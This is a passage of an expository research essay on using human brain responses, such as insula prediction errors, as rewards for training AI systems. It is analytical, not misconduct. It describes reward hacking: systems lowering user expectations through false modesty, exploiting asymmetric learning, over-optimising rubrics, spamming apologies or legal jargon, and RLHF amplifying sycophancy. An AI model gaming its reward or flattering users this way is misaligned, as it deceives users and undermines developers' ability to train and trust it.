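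Money tasks can be much less reliable. *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates* (Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack, 2024) analysed data from three groups of 60, 81 and 119 people in 240 different ways. Each person had been scanned twice while they waited for possible winnings. Across the areas that the task activates, the typical intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two sessions was 0.15 in one group and 0.21 in the others.

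The best of the 240 analyses reached a reliability of 0.43 to 0.55 between two runs on the same day. But those analyses compared the cue for a large win with no cue, instead of with a cue that offered nothing. Some of the reliable signal may therefore come just from seeing a shape and getting ready to press a button.

More scanning would solve the problem if it were only noise, but the response itself may also change between sessions. With an ICC of 0.2 for one session, the standard formula for averaging k sessions, 0.2k / (1 + 0.2(k − 1)), reaches 0.8 at 16 sessions, assuming the response stays the same. In *Accounting for Dynamic Fluctuations across Time when Examining fMRI Test-Retest Reliability*, 37 people played a guessing game twice, about a week apart. The ventral striatum tracked signed prediction errors in the first session but significantly less in the second, while its response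 to expected reward increased. *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* found no significant change of this kind with repeated sessions, but its ICCs for a money task were only 0.07 to 0.15.

The insula looks somewhat more reliable than these averages. Korucuoglu and colleagues scanned 44 young adults twice, about eight months apart, as they tried to stop themselves pressing a button. On trials where they failed to stop, the anterior insula on both sides had fair reliability. *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* cites a more relevant 2015 result, in which the right anterior insula's response while people waited for a possible large loss had an ICC above 0.50 over more than two and a half years. Neither result covers the response when someone learns how a gamble turned out, so we can still only guess how reliable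 that response is.

Longer recording improved reliability only slightly in the stopping task. The average ICC for error responses across the whole brain was 0.31 for the first six minutes, 0.26 for the next six, and 0.36 for both combined. Korucuoglu and colleagues suggest that practice, tiredness or wandering attention may explain the drop in the second six minutes. The same factors could affect recordings from annotators, who work for hours.

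I don't conclude from these numbers that the insula is too unreliable to use, because the ICC measures something slightly different.

ICCs measure how well a scan ranks people. If everyone's insula responded to bad answers in the same way, there would be no differences between people to measure, and the ICC would be near zero even if the signal were ideal for training. A developer needs to know how well one person's responses separate good answers from bad ones, and whether a decoder fitted to that person still works a month later. Low ICCs are a reason to doubt that the decoder will still work, but they are weak evidence about how well the responses separate good answers from bad ones.

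### Predicting the scan from EEG

Because scanners are expensive, some researchers record EEG instead and use a model to estimate what fMRI would have shown. They train these models on data from people who wore an EEG cap inside a scanner. *NeuroBOLT* (2024) used 26 electrodes and people at rest. Its model tracked activity in the thalamus, deep in the brain, about as well as in some parts of the cortex, and it worked on people it hadn't been trained on. The paper describes correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 as strong for this kind of prediction, which means the model accounts for 16 to 25% of the variance in the real signal.

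Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since improved on earlier models in *Learning Neurovascular Codes for EEG-to-fMRI Synthesis*, using eight datasets with 61,646 pairs of EEG windows and scans. For people whose data was not used in training, their model's average correlation was about 20% higher in relative terms than the best competing EEG encoder's (0.30 would become 0.36, for example).

Their model takes 16 seconds of EEG and generates a range of possible fMRI responses, because different activity inside the brain can produce the same activity at the scalp, and because the link between neurons and blood flow varies between regions and people. Giving a range is a reasonable way to represent this uncertainty, but it doesn't remove it, since the model can only use what reached the scalp. A model can learn from paired scans which EEG features go with insula activity, and that might improve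 a decoder. But if good and bad surprises in the insula leave the same trace at the scalp, no amount of training will separate them.

Deep regions also call for caution because drowsiness affects activity across the whole brain. A model could therefore predict a deep region's activity at rest quite well just by detecting drowsiness in the EEG. It would then fail to predict the brief response to a particular answer, which is the only part a developer wants.

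### Predicting the response without a person

Other models predict brain activity directly from text, sound or video, without an annotator. The leading one is Meta's TRIBE v2, described in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. D'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained it on brain scans recorded over many hours as 25 people took in films, clips and stories, then tested it on scans of 695 others. The model feeds the material through three existing AI models, one each for text, sound and video, and learns to turn their internal activity into a map of brain activity.

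TRIBE v2 predicts a group's average brain response better than any one person's. On the cleanest dataset, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group average, about twice that of a typical participant's own scan. An earlier version won the 2025 Algonauts competition, in which 263 teams predicted four individuals' responses to films. The winning model's average correlation was 0.21. Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the scans, which no model could predict.

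The best available guide to the insula is another entry in that competition, *The ISLab Solution to the Algonauts Challenge 2025* (Corsico, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025), which reported accuracy by brain network. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity was 0.39 for the visual network and 0.22 for the ventral attention network, which includes much of the anterior insula along with other regions. The model therefore accounted for about 5% of the variation in the ventral attention network. These scores are for episodes of *Friends*, the series that supplied most of the training data. On unfamiliar films, the average correlation over the whole cortex fell from 0.27 to 0.16.

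A model like this also wasn't trained on data from people winning or losing anything. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the brain as a passive observer and leaves out touch, smell and balance. These limits hardly matter for the visual cortex, but they exclude most of what drives the insula, which responds to stakes, expectations and the state of the body.

Two independent tests suggest where such predictions hold up. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) tested TRIBE v2 on the charts from an older experiment with human volunteers. The model got the direction of 11 of 14 differences right, and guessing would get at least 11 right about 3% of the time. Its predictions matched the volunteers' responses mainly in visual areas. The volunteers answered questions about the charts, but the researchers had no straightforward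 way to give the model a question. This would be a serious limitation with chatbot answers, because whether an answer is disappointing depends on what the person asked for.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, ran TRIBE on 48 YouTube videos and checked whether the brain activity it predicted rose at the moments viewers most often replayed. For the anterior insula, the correlation was 0.037, indistinguishable from zero. Replaying isn't the same as liking, since people often replay something because they missed it, but a useful engagement signal ought to have some connection with this sort of everyday behaviour.

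A program trained on the predicted brain activity seemed to forecast replays, with a correlation of 0.47. But guessing the average replay curve of the other videos, without using any brain activity, gave the same correlation. The program had learned that people replay the openings of videos. Anyone who trains a reward on predicted brain responses could be misled in the same way, and wouldn't notice without this comparison.

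Sahu and Pandey think averaging is part of the problem, because a model that learns the typical response discards differences between people that behaviour may depend on. Fine-tuning partly helps. TRIBE v2 predicted a new person's responses significantly better after fine-tuning on up to an hour of their scans, but this requires scanning each new person.

A predicted response is therefore a second learned model, with errors of its own, stacked on top of whatever the insula fails to reveal. Suppose the model correctly predicts whether a person's insula response would be high or low 70% of the time, and a real high or low response correctly indicates displeasure or its absence 65% of the time. If the errors are independent, the final label is right when both steps are right or both are wrong:

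0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.56

A label with 56% accuracy carries about 0.01 bits of information, a fiftieth of what a label with 90% accuracy carries. TRIBE v2 always gives the same prediction for the same material, so repeating its predictions doesn't average out its errors. This limits what a developer would gain by generating fifty times as many labels, even though predicted labels cost almost nothing.

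### Consent and the law

Donoso expects future discoveries to reveal new signals in existing recordings. This gives developers a reason to start collecting now, but it means annotators would be agreeing to uses that nobody has thought of yet. Removing names from the files may not protect people either. In a test by Sun and colleagues, a program trained on real scans identified participants slightly better from fMRI signals their model had generated from EEG than from real fMRI signals.

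Laws on neural data are recent and uneven. Colorado's House Bill 24-1058 (2024) added neural data to the sensitive data that companies need consent to process, but only if they use it or intend to use it to identify someone. The state's privacy act also excludes people acting in a job or business role, which probably leaves out paid annotators. California's Senate Bill 1223 (2024) has no such identification test, and the privacy law it amends covers workers. It lets people limit what a company does with their neural data, rather than requiring the company to ask first. UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

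The European Union's AI Act may be the biggest obstacle. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, even if the worker consents. The act's examples of emotions include surprise as well as sadness and satisfaction, so a company couldn't easily avoid the ban by arguing that insula activity reflects surprise.

Predicted responses raise fewer of these problems. California's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it would probably not cover a response that TRIBE v2 predicts from a video. It would still cover the scans used to train the model.

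## Whether a prediction error can serve as a reward

Even if the recording problems were solved and a developer could measure a person's reward prediction error exactly after every answer from an AI system, the error would still compare the answer with what the person expected. A system could therefore score high because its answers were good or because the person expected bad ones.

### A fixed expectation

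Training a system on prediction errors instead of rewards does no harm if the expectation never changes. Someone who always expects 0.6 and receives outcomes worth 1, 0.5 and 0 has errors of 0.4, −0.1 and −0.6. The errors have the same order and spacing as the outcomes, so a system that learns to raise the error also learns to raise the reward.

In the usual kind of training, developers already subtract a number, called the baseline, from the reward. The algorithm makes each answer more likely in proportion to r − b, where r is the reward and b is the baseline. Suppose the system is equally likely to write answer A, worth 1, or answer B, worth 0.5. In the standard calculation, each answer shifts the system by half of r − b, towards A if it wrote A and away from A if it wrote B. With no baseline, the shifts are 0.5 towards A and 0.25 away from A, which average 0.125 towards A. With a baseline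 of 0.6, r − b is negative for B, so the shifts are 0.2 and 0.05, both towards A, which again average 0.125. The system learns the same thing on average, but the individual shifts vary much less.

Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that this works as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which answer the system wrote. A common baseline is the average score of several answers to the same prompt. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced that average with a constant. With a baseline of 0, the language model learned only from its correct answers, and with a baseline of 1, only from its wrong ones. On the first attempt at a problem, both versions did about as well as the standard method.

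Large training systems, however, often learn from answers that a slightly different version of the model wrote, and they reweight those answers to compensate. Han and Hu point out that if developers also limit those weights to keep training stable, adding a constant to every reward does change what the model learns. A person's expectation, though constant, is then no longer harmless unless the algorithm corrects for it.

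### Human feedback as an advantage

Reinforcement learning has a name for how much better an action is than usual. The advantage of action a in situation s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the reward the system can expect after taking that action and V is the reward it can expect on average in that situation. A prediction error is a noisy measurement of the same thing. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the link for longer tasks, where the error also has to count any change in outlook. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, this temporal difference error is

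δ = r + V(new situation) − V(old situation)

and its average for a given action is that action's advantage.

People seem to give feedback of roughly this kind without being asked. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had online volunteers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without walking through green ones. The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some volunteers saw it walk through the green squares, some saw it take a long detour around them, and others saw it take the best route. In the third round, every volunteer saw it take the detour, and they rated its first step from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). The average rating was +9.8 from those who had seen it walk through the green squares, −18.3 from those who had already seen the detour, and −10.8 from those who had seen the best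 route.

So the feedback depended on what the dog had done before. It didn't match the advantage exactly, because a dog that repeats its usual detour is doing no better or worse than usual and should have scored about zero. Perhaps people punished the dog for failing to improve.

MacGlashan and colleagues then built an algorithm, COACH, that puts human feedback where a learning program would normally use the temporal difference error. In COACH, "the human replaces the critic", which is the part of the program that estimates value (*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, 2021). One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) later proved that a variant of COACH converges if the feedback equals the advantage.

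Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to comparisons in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. They argue that when people compare two stretches of behaviour, they judge how far each fell short of the best available choices. A model fitted to such comparisons gives the best action in every situation a score of 0 and every other action a negative score. Using these scores as rewards does no harm if they are exact, because the highest possible total is 0 and the system gets it by always choosing the best action.

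Fitted scores are never exact, though. If a loop of actions that ends where it started scores slightly above 0 in total, the system can gain by repeating it forever. If every loop scores below 0, the system gains by ending the task, even when it should carry on. Treating the scores as rewards changed performance in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and this explanation predicted the direction of the change in 73 of those. Knox and colleagues prefer choosing the action with the highest score. They add that chatbot developers mostly avoid the problem by accident, because they train on each reply as if nothing followed it.

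*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) refines the idea by accounting for how well the system would act after the choice in question, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts a model of this type to language models. All of this supports using a person's prediction error to judge a single action, but it offers much less support for adding the errors up.

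### When expectations adapt

People get used to things. Under the learning rule V ← V + αδ, each trial changes the expectation by αδ. Adding up these changes over a series of trials gives

final V − initial V = α × (sum of the errors)

so

sum of the errors = (final V − initial V) / α

The individual outcomes no longer appear, so only the starting and finishing expectations matter. The table shows a steady reward of 1 for someone who initially expects 0 and has a learning rate of 0.25.

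| Trial | Expectation before | Error | Total error so far | Total reward so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.31 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 3.77 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.99 | 20 |

The total error can never exceed 4, because the expectation can never rise above 1. A system therefore earns hardly more for a thousand perfect answers than for twenty. It also loses little by giving worthless answers first. A system that gives 99 worthless answers and then 20 perfect ones earns 3.99, compared with 4.00 for one that gives 119 perfect answers.

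Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, defined an agent's happiness as its temporal difference error and proved that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, sees this as useful for an agent that has to choose its own goals, because an agent that pursues positive errors moves on once it has learned to solve a maze instead of solving it forever. This tendency is less helpful in an assistant that should keep giving good answers after people have come to expect them.

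The fading does no harm if training uses each error once, immediately, to adjust the answer that caused it. The person's expectation then reflects earlier answers, not the current one, so it remains a valid baseline. Once every answer is good, the errors are zero and the system stops changing. MacGlashan and colleagues count this as an advantage because the trainer can gradually stop giving feedback.

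Prediction errors are misleading rewards if developers store them and treat them as scores. Suppose an early version of a system gives an answer worth 0.5 to someone who expects 0.3, and a later version gives an answer worth 0.9 to someone who has come to expect 0.9. The errors are +0.2 and 0, so a reward model fitted to the pooled recordings would score the worse answer higher. Donoso's proposal to have a second model predict brain responses to unread answers would have this problem if the brain response were a prediction error.

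MacGlashan and colleagues showed that a reward could lead a robot to abandon a correct action when it was trained with TAMER, an older algorithm that treats feedback as a measure of how good an action is. They used many rewards in quick succession to teach the robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, and they taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward, weaker than the earlier bursts. TAMER then lowered its estimate of how good staying still was, and the robot moved forward. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still.

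A decent answer can also disappoint a user who expected a better one. An answer worth 0.5 gives an error of +0.5 for a new user who expects 0 and −0.5 for a loyal user who expects 1. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) uses the same mechanism to explain why people feel distress when they lose something they had stopped noticing.

None of this rules out prediction errors as an addition to some other reward. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, gave simulated agents a reward with three weighted parts:

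w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

The second part compares the task reward with what the agent expected from that action, and the third compares it with an aspiration level, ρ. Agents with all three parts received less of this combined reward, but they learned faster and earned more task reward in a wide range of environments, especially where rewards were rare or kept changing. They did badly when the aspiration level was too high or the options were too similar. But Dubey and colleagues chose the weights by checking which ones produced the most task reward, and a developer who needs a brain signal because nobody can measure the task reward can't choose them that way.

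### Lowering expectations first

If the errors measure improvement on what a person expected, a system can raise them by making the person expect less. Suppose a person expects 0.8 and a system can give answers worth 1 every time. The system will earn a total of (1 − 0.8)/0.25 = 0.8. If the person's expectation first drops to 0.2, the system will earn (1 − 0.2)/0.25 = 3.2 for the same answers.

The system can't gain by giving bad answers first, as long as every error counts. Lowering the expectation from 0.8 to 0.2 that way produces errors that sum to (0.2 − 0.8)/0.25 = −2.4, which leaves the total at 0.8. But the system could open with a warning that the answer is only a rough guess. The warning is bad news and should produce a negative error as the person reads it. A developer who records only the reaction to the finished answer would miss that error and reward the system for false modesty.

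The rewards and penalties also cancel only if people learn equally fast from good and bad news. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 after good surprises and 0.4 after bad ones. Raising the expectation from 0 to 1 then adds 1/0.2 = 5 to the total reward, and lowering it back to 0 subtracts only 1/0.4 = 2.5. A system that repeatedly let people down and then won them back would gain 2.5 per cycle. If the two rates were swapped, it would lose 2.5. The cycle would also produce a net reward if the signal responded more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones.

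A well-known theorem in reinforcement learning shows when a system can't gain extra reward from such loops. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that developers can add a bonus of the form Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation) to the task reward, where Φ is any fixed score for situations. Over a whole task the intermediate scores cancel, so the bonus adds the same amount whatever the system does. The temporal difference error is the task reward plus a bonus of this form, with the expectation V as the score. So while V stays fixed, the error is a safe reward even in long tasks.

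The simpler error, r − V, doesn't have this protection. Suppose a conversation has one question left. The person expects 0.9 from an answer about cooking and 0.2 from one about law, and the system would deliver 0.95 and 0.5. The simple errors are 0.05 for cooking and 0.3 for law, so the system gets more reward by changing the subject to law. The full error also includes the person's disappointment at the change, 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, which brings the total for law to −0.4. To use the full error, a developer would have to record the person's reaction to the change of subject as well as to the answer.

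Gershman argues that an agent rewarded for a mixture of value and prediction error would find it hard to cheat. If it made everything rewarding, its errors would fall to zero, and if it slowed its own learning to keep them large, it would lose value. Daswani and Leike describe what happens when that loss of value doesn't count against the agent. An agent that fixed its expectations below the worst possible result would be happy at every step, but it wouldn't do anything sensible. In both papers the expectations belong to the agent, but a prediction error measured in a person's brain depends on that person's expectations, which the system can lower without becoming any worse at its task.

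### When the signal gives only the size of the error

Some of the best evidence on the anterior insula suggests that it responds to surprise in either direction. If its signal is the size of the gap between outcome and expectation, someone who expects 0.6 would produce signals of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 for outcomes of 1, 0.5 and 0. Training an AI system to raise the signal would therefore favour the worst outcome, while training it to lower the signal would favour the 0.5, a mediocre answer close to what the person expected.

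Over many trials, the signal fades to zero if results are steadily good or steadily bad, but not if they alternate between 1 and 0. With a learning rate of 0.25, the expectation eventually alternates between about 0.43 just before each 1 and about 0.57 just before each 0. Each result then differs from the expectation by about 0.57, and the signal stays at that level for as long as the results alternate.

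A real person would soon notice such a simple pattern, and the surprise would disappear. But if a coin toss decided each result, there would be no pattern to notice, and the signal would still average 0.5 per trial. Training to raise the signal therefore favours an erratic system, and training to lower it favours a predictable one, even if that system is useless.

Researchers do use unsigned errors as a reward, but for exploration. *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL* (2019) and *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) both direct a program towards situations it predicts badly, because it has most to learn there. They keep the task reward as a separate objective, which defines the program's ultimate goal. Unsigned errors can cause problems even in exploration. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman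 Error Maximization* (2024) notes that a program can prolong a task to collect many small errors, and prevents this by counting only the largest one. Gershman adds that programs that seek out bad surprises as well as good ones may spend a lot of time in situations they should avoid.

### Recovering the reward

Since the error is r − V, a developer who knew V could add it back to get r. If a person follows the simple learning rule, the developer can track V from the recorded errors, because V equals the initial expectation plus α times the sum of the errors so far. A wrong guess about the initial expectation shifts all of that person's estimated rewards by the same amount, which does little harm.

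A wrong guess about the learning rate is worse. If the true rate is 0.25 and the developer assumes 0.125, the estimated expectation for a steady reward of 1 rises only to 0.5 instead of 1. The reconstructed reward starts at 1 and falls to 0.5, even though the answers are just as good. The developer also needs to know how much signal corresponds to how much reward, and what else has changed the person's expectations, such as a friend's recommendation. Small recording errors can also add up. If every reading is too high by 0.02, the estimated expectation is too high by 0.5 after 100 trials.

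Asking people what they expect would solve most of this problem, but anyone who can report an expectation can also rate the AI's answer directly. If the signal is unsigned, even knowing the expectation isn't enough to recover the outcome, since an expectation of 0.6 and a surprise of 0.4 could mean an outcome of either 1 or 0.2.

When two answers are compared against the same expectation V, V doesn't need to be known, because (r_A − V) − (r_B − V) = r_A − r_B. Reward models need only such differences. But people read one answer at a time, and the first changes what they expect from the second. If someone with a learning rate of 0.25 expects 0.2 and reads an answer worth 0.8, the first error is 0.6 and the expectation rises to 0.35. If the next answer is worth 0.9, the second error is only 0.55, so the worse answer appears better.

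Showing the answers in the opposite order to half the readers fixes this. For those readers, the errors are 0.7 for the better answer and 0.425 for the worse one. Averaged over both orders, the better answer leads by about 0.11, close to the true difference of 0.1. This correction requires the two groups of readers to start with similar expectations and learn at similar rates.

It also requires that the answers themselves don't set the expectation. Suppose two answers are both worth 0.8, but one begins modestly and lowers the expectation to 0.4, while the other begins confidently and raises it to 0.7. Their prediction errors are then 0.4 and 0.1. Because the expectation depends on the answer, it isn't a valid baseline. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that using such a baseline biases training and can leave the system with worse behaviour. A developer would need to know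 what the person expected before they read the first word of the answer.

The least demanding option is still to use the signal only to flag answers for someone to check. The developer then needs to know only how large a response an ordinary, expected answer produces, not the expectation itself. The main weakness is that people get used to bad answers too. If someone expects 0.6 and keeps getting answers worth 0, their surprise falls from 0.6 to 0.45, 0.34 and then 0.25. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the first three answers but not the fourth, although it is just as bad. Bringing in new readers and checking a random sample of unflagged answers would catch many of these cases. Developers would also have to avoid training the system to raise fewer flags, since it could do that by giving consistently bad answers.

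## Where human affect and learned reward models differ

A person's pleasure at an answer and a reward model's high score both suggest that the answer was good, but they depend on different things and go wrong in different ways.

| | Human affect | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to | The answer, and also the person's expectations, stakes, health and mood | The text of the prompt and the answer |
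| Whose judgement | One person's, at one moment | Many raters' choices, pooled into one score |
| Change over time | Continuous | Only when developers retrain it |
| Typical failure | The person enjoys something they later regret, or dislikes something they needed | The AI system finds bad answers that score well |

### A vaccine that made losses count for more

Harrison, Voon and colleagues (2016) found in *A Neurocomputational Account of How Inflammation Enhances Sensitivity to Punishments Versus Rewards* that a mild immune reaction, like expectations, can change a person's response to the same outcome. They gave 24 healthy volunteers a typhoid vaccine in one session and a saline injection in another, a week apart, and neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew which was which. About three hours after each injection, the volunteers learned by trial and error which symbols tended to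 win a pound and which tended to lose one, at 80/20 odds. Eighteen of them did this in an fMRI scanner.

The vaccine more than doubled the blood level of interleukin-6, a marker of inflammation. It also made people more sensitive to losses relative to gains. They chose the winning symbol less often and avoided the losing symbol more often. Neither change was statistically reliable by itself, but the difference between them was. In the learning model, a loss counted for more after the vaccine, while the learning rate and the randomness of people's choices did not reliably change. This is roughly the reverse of the result in patients with insula tumours, for whom losses counted for less.

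The scans were consistent with the behaviour. After the vaccine, activity in the ventral striatum followed reward prediction errors less closely, and activity in part of the right insula followed punishment prediction errors more closely. The location of the insula effect is doubtful because the paper lists its "anterior insula" peak for punishment errors at coordinates well behind the anterior insula, perhaps because of a stray minus sign.

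The volunteers had little reason to suspect that their judgement had changed. They felt more tired after the vaccine than after saline, but their temperature and symptoms such as aching joints did not reliably differ between the two sessions. Their mood score fell by 4.8 points after the vaccine and 2.2 points after saline, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A shift like this can change which of two answers a person responds to better. Suppose one answer contains an idea worth 3 to the reader and a condescending remark that takes away 2, for a total of 1, while a blander answer is worth 0.5. If losses count 30% more than usual (a made-up figure), the first answer is worth 3 − 2.6 = 0.4, and the reader prefers the blander one. Inflammation changed the balance between gains and losses, whereas scaling both by the same factor would have kept the first answer ahead.

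A reward model gives the same answer the same score every day. Some of the people whose ratings it learned from were probably ill at the time, but the effect of illness mostly averages out over thousands of raters. Developers could also average brain signals over many people, but they would lose the information about individual readers that makes affect attractive as a training signal.

### A preference for good endings

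Affect also depends on the order of events. In *Retrospective Valuation of Experienced Outcome Encoded in Distinct Reward Representations*, Vestergaard and Schultz (2020) scanned 27 men as they watched pairs of "pots of money", each a rapid stream of gold coins of different sizes. The coins tended to grow in one stream and shrink in the other. Both streams contained the same coins, except that the researchers had usually removed a few from one. The men then chose the pot they preferred. The order of the coins did not affect a pot's value, so the pot with more coins was always at least as good.

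Many of the men still favoured growing streams, which Vestergaard and Schultz call the "Banker's fallacy". They explain it with a running total that leaks. Each new coin, worth x, adds to the total y, but a fraction a of the old total drains away first:

y ← (1 − a)y + x

Suppose a is 0.2. A shrinking stream of coins worth 3, 2, 2 and 1 has a true total of 8 and a leaky total of 5.42. A growing stream of coins worth 2, 2 and 3 has a true total of 7 but a leaky total of 5.88, because the biggest coin came last and none of its value has leaked away yet. Someone who judges by the leaky total therefore picks the stream that is worth less.

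The 17 men with the leakiest totals chose wrongly 27% of the time, compared with 11% for the other ten, who mostly erred when the options were close. When a stream ended, amygdala activity tracked the stream's true total. Anterior insula activity tracked the difference between the true total and the leaky one, but only in the men who made more mistakes. This restriction is partly unavoidable, because the difference hardly varies in someone whose total barely leaks. The scans can't show that the insula activity caused the bad choices.

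The amygdala result helps the case for brain signals, because it suggests that the brain can hold an accurate evaluation that a person's choices don't reflect. The insula result is more of a warning. If the same thing happens when people read, a system trained to lower the insula's response would learn to save its best material for last, even when giving the answer first and the caveats afterwards would be more useful. Ratings might not avoid this problem, since the men's choices had the same bias.

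### What feels good and what people would choose on reflection

With coins, there is a right answer to how good the experience was, but there isn't one for most things people ask an AI system about. For those, the best available standard may be what the person would choose after thinking it over. People's feelings often conflict with that choice. Most people would want to know that they owe more tax than they thought, that a lump needs a biopsy, or that the proof they plan to submit tomorrow has a gap in it, even though they wouldn't enjoy hearing it.

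Conversely, people would rather avoid some things that feel good. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives the example of addictive drugs in *Reward Function Design* (2025). Many people refuse to try a drug because they expect to like it too much. Some people with an addiction take medicines that make alcohol unpleasant or block opioids' effects, which is a way of changing their own reward signal. A system that learned only from how good the drug feels would offer it to them.

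In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that risked leaving users with false beliefs, moral judgements taken from the chatbot, or decisions that weren't really their own. The most common kind of severe risk appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

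The researchers found about 50 cases in which people sent partners, relatives or love interests messages that Claude had written or coached. Many of them quickly regretted it, and one typical reaction was "I should have listened to my own intuition." In about 50 other cases, people acted on conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and most of them kept believing. A developer who penalized answers only when users regretted acting on them would therefore miss some of the worst cases.

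People who rate conversations may not be typical, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want to hand over decisions. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that approval in the moment is a good measure of benefit. An affective signal would depend on the moment at least as much as a thumbs-up does, and possibly more, because a person can pause before clicking.

A person's affect also reflects only their own feelings. A user who sends a devastating message to an ex-partner may be delighted with it, but the ex-partner's reaction is not recorded.

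### What goes wrong with a fixed reward model

Reward models can also overlook some people's preferences by averaging across raters. If 70% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 30% a gentle one, the Bradley–Terry formula scores the blunt answer 0.85 higher, and training pushes the system to be blunt with everyone. A signal from the person who asked could in principle show that this person needed a gentler answer.

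A reward model can score answers nobody has read. This is its main advantage and also its main weakness, because the system in training can drift towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard demonstration, a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues. As they trained a system further from its starting point, its score from the reward model kept rising, but its score from a stronger "gold" reward model, which stood in for true quality, rose and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

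Recent experiments have found overoptimization outside ordinary reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. In a test on medical questions unlike those in training, the rubric score and the gold score rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The rubric score kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the model was worse than at step 240. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

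*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model that barely benefited from training before it got worse. Between steps 15 and 45, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points. Its answers had also grown by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, which made them look more authoritative.

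Sometimes the flaw in a reward model is very simple. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The system being trained learned to apologise and kept doing so until the training run collapsed.

A human reader would soon have lost patience with the apologies. Live human reactions have this advantage over a fixed score, though people can also get used to things they should keep objecting to. Developers can imitate this advantage by collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

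An imperfect reward model doesn't always cause trouble. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still correct, so picking the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Errors matter when they favour a kind of answer that the system can learn to produce more of, such as answers that agree with the user.

### How training on approval can produce flattery

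In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it had become too flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on human preferences makes it worse.

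The simplest case has two kinds of answer to a user who believes something false. Some answers agree and others correct the mistake. Suppose that all the agreeing answers get the same score and so do all the correcting ones, and call the first score minus the second the gap. If k measures how hard training pushes towards high scores, then

odds of agreeing after training = odds of agreeing before × e^(k × gap)

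A model that agrees 20% of the time has odds of agreeing of 0.25. If the gap is 1 and k is 1, training raises the odds to 0.68, so the model agrees 40% of the time. Doubling k raises this to 65%. If answers that correct the user score higher, so that the gap is −1, training with k at 1 reduces agreement to 8%. Training therefore makes whichever kind of answer the reward model scores higher more common.

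Reward models score correcting a user's mistake above agreeing with it more often than not, but the exceptions are common enough to matter. Shapira and colleagues took many questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. They then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the top-scoring one increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

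The bias comes from the raters, who may prefer the answer that feels kinder to the user or may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that if raters share the mistake, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

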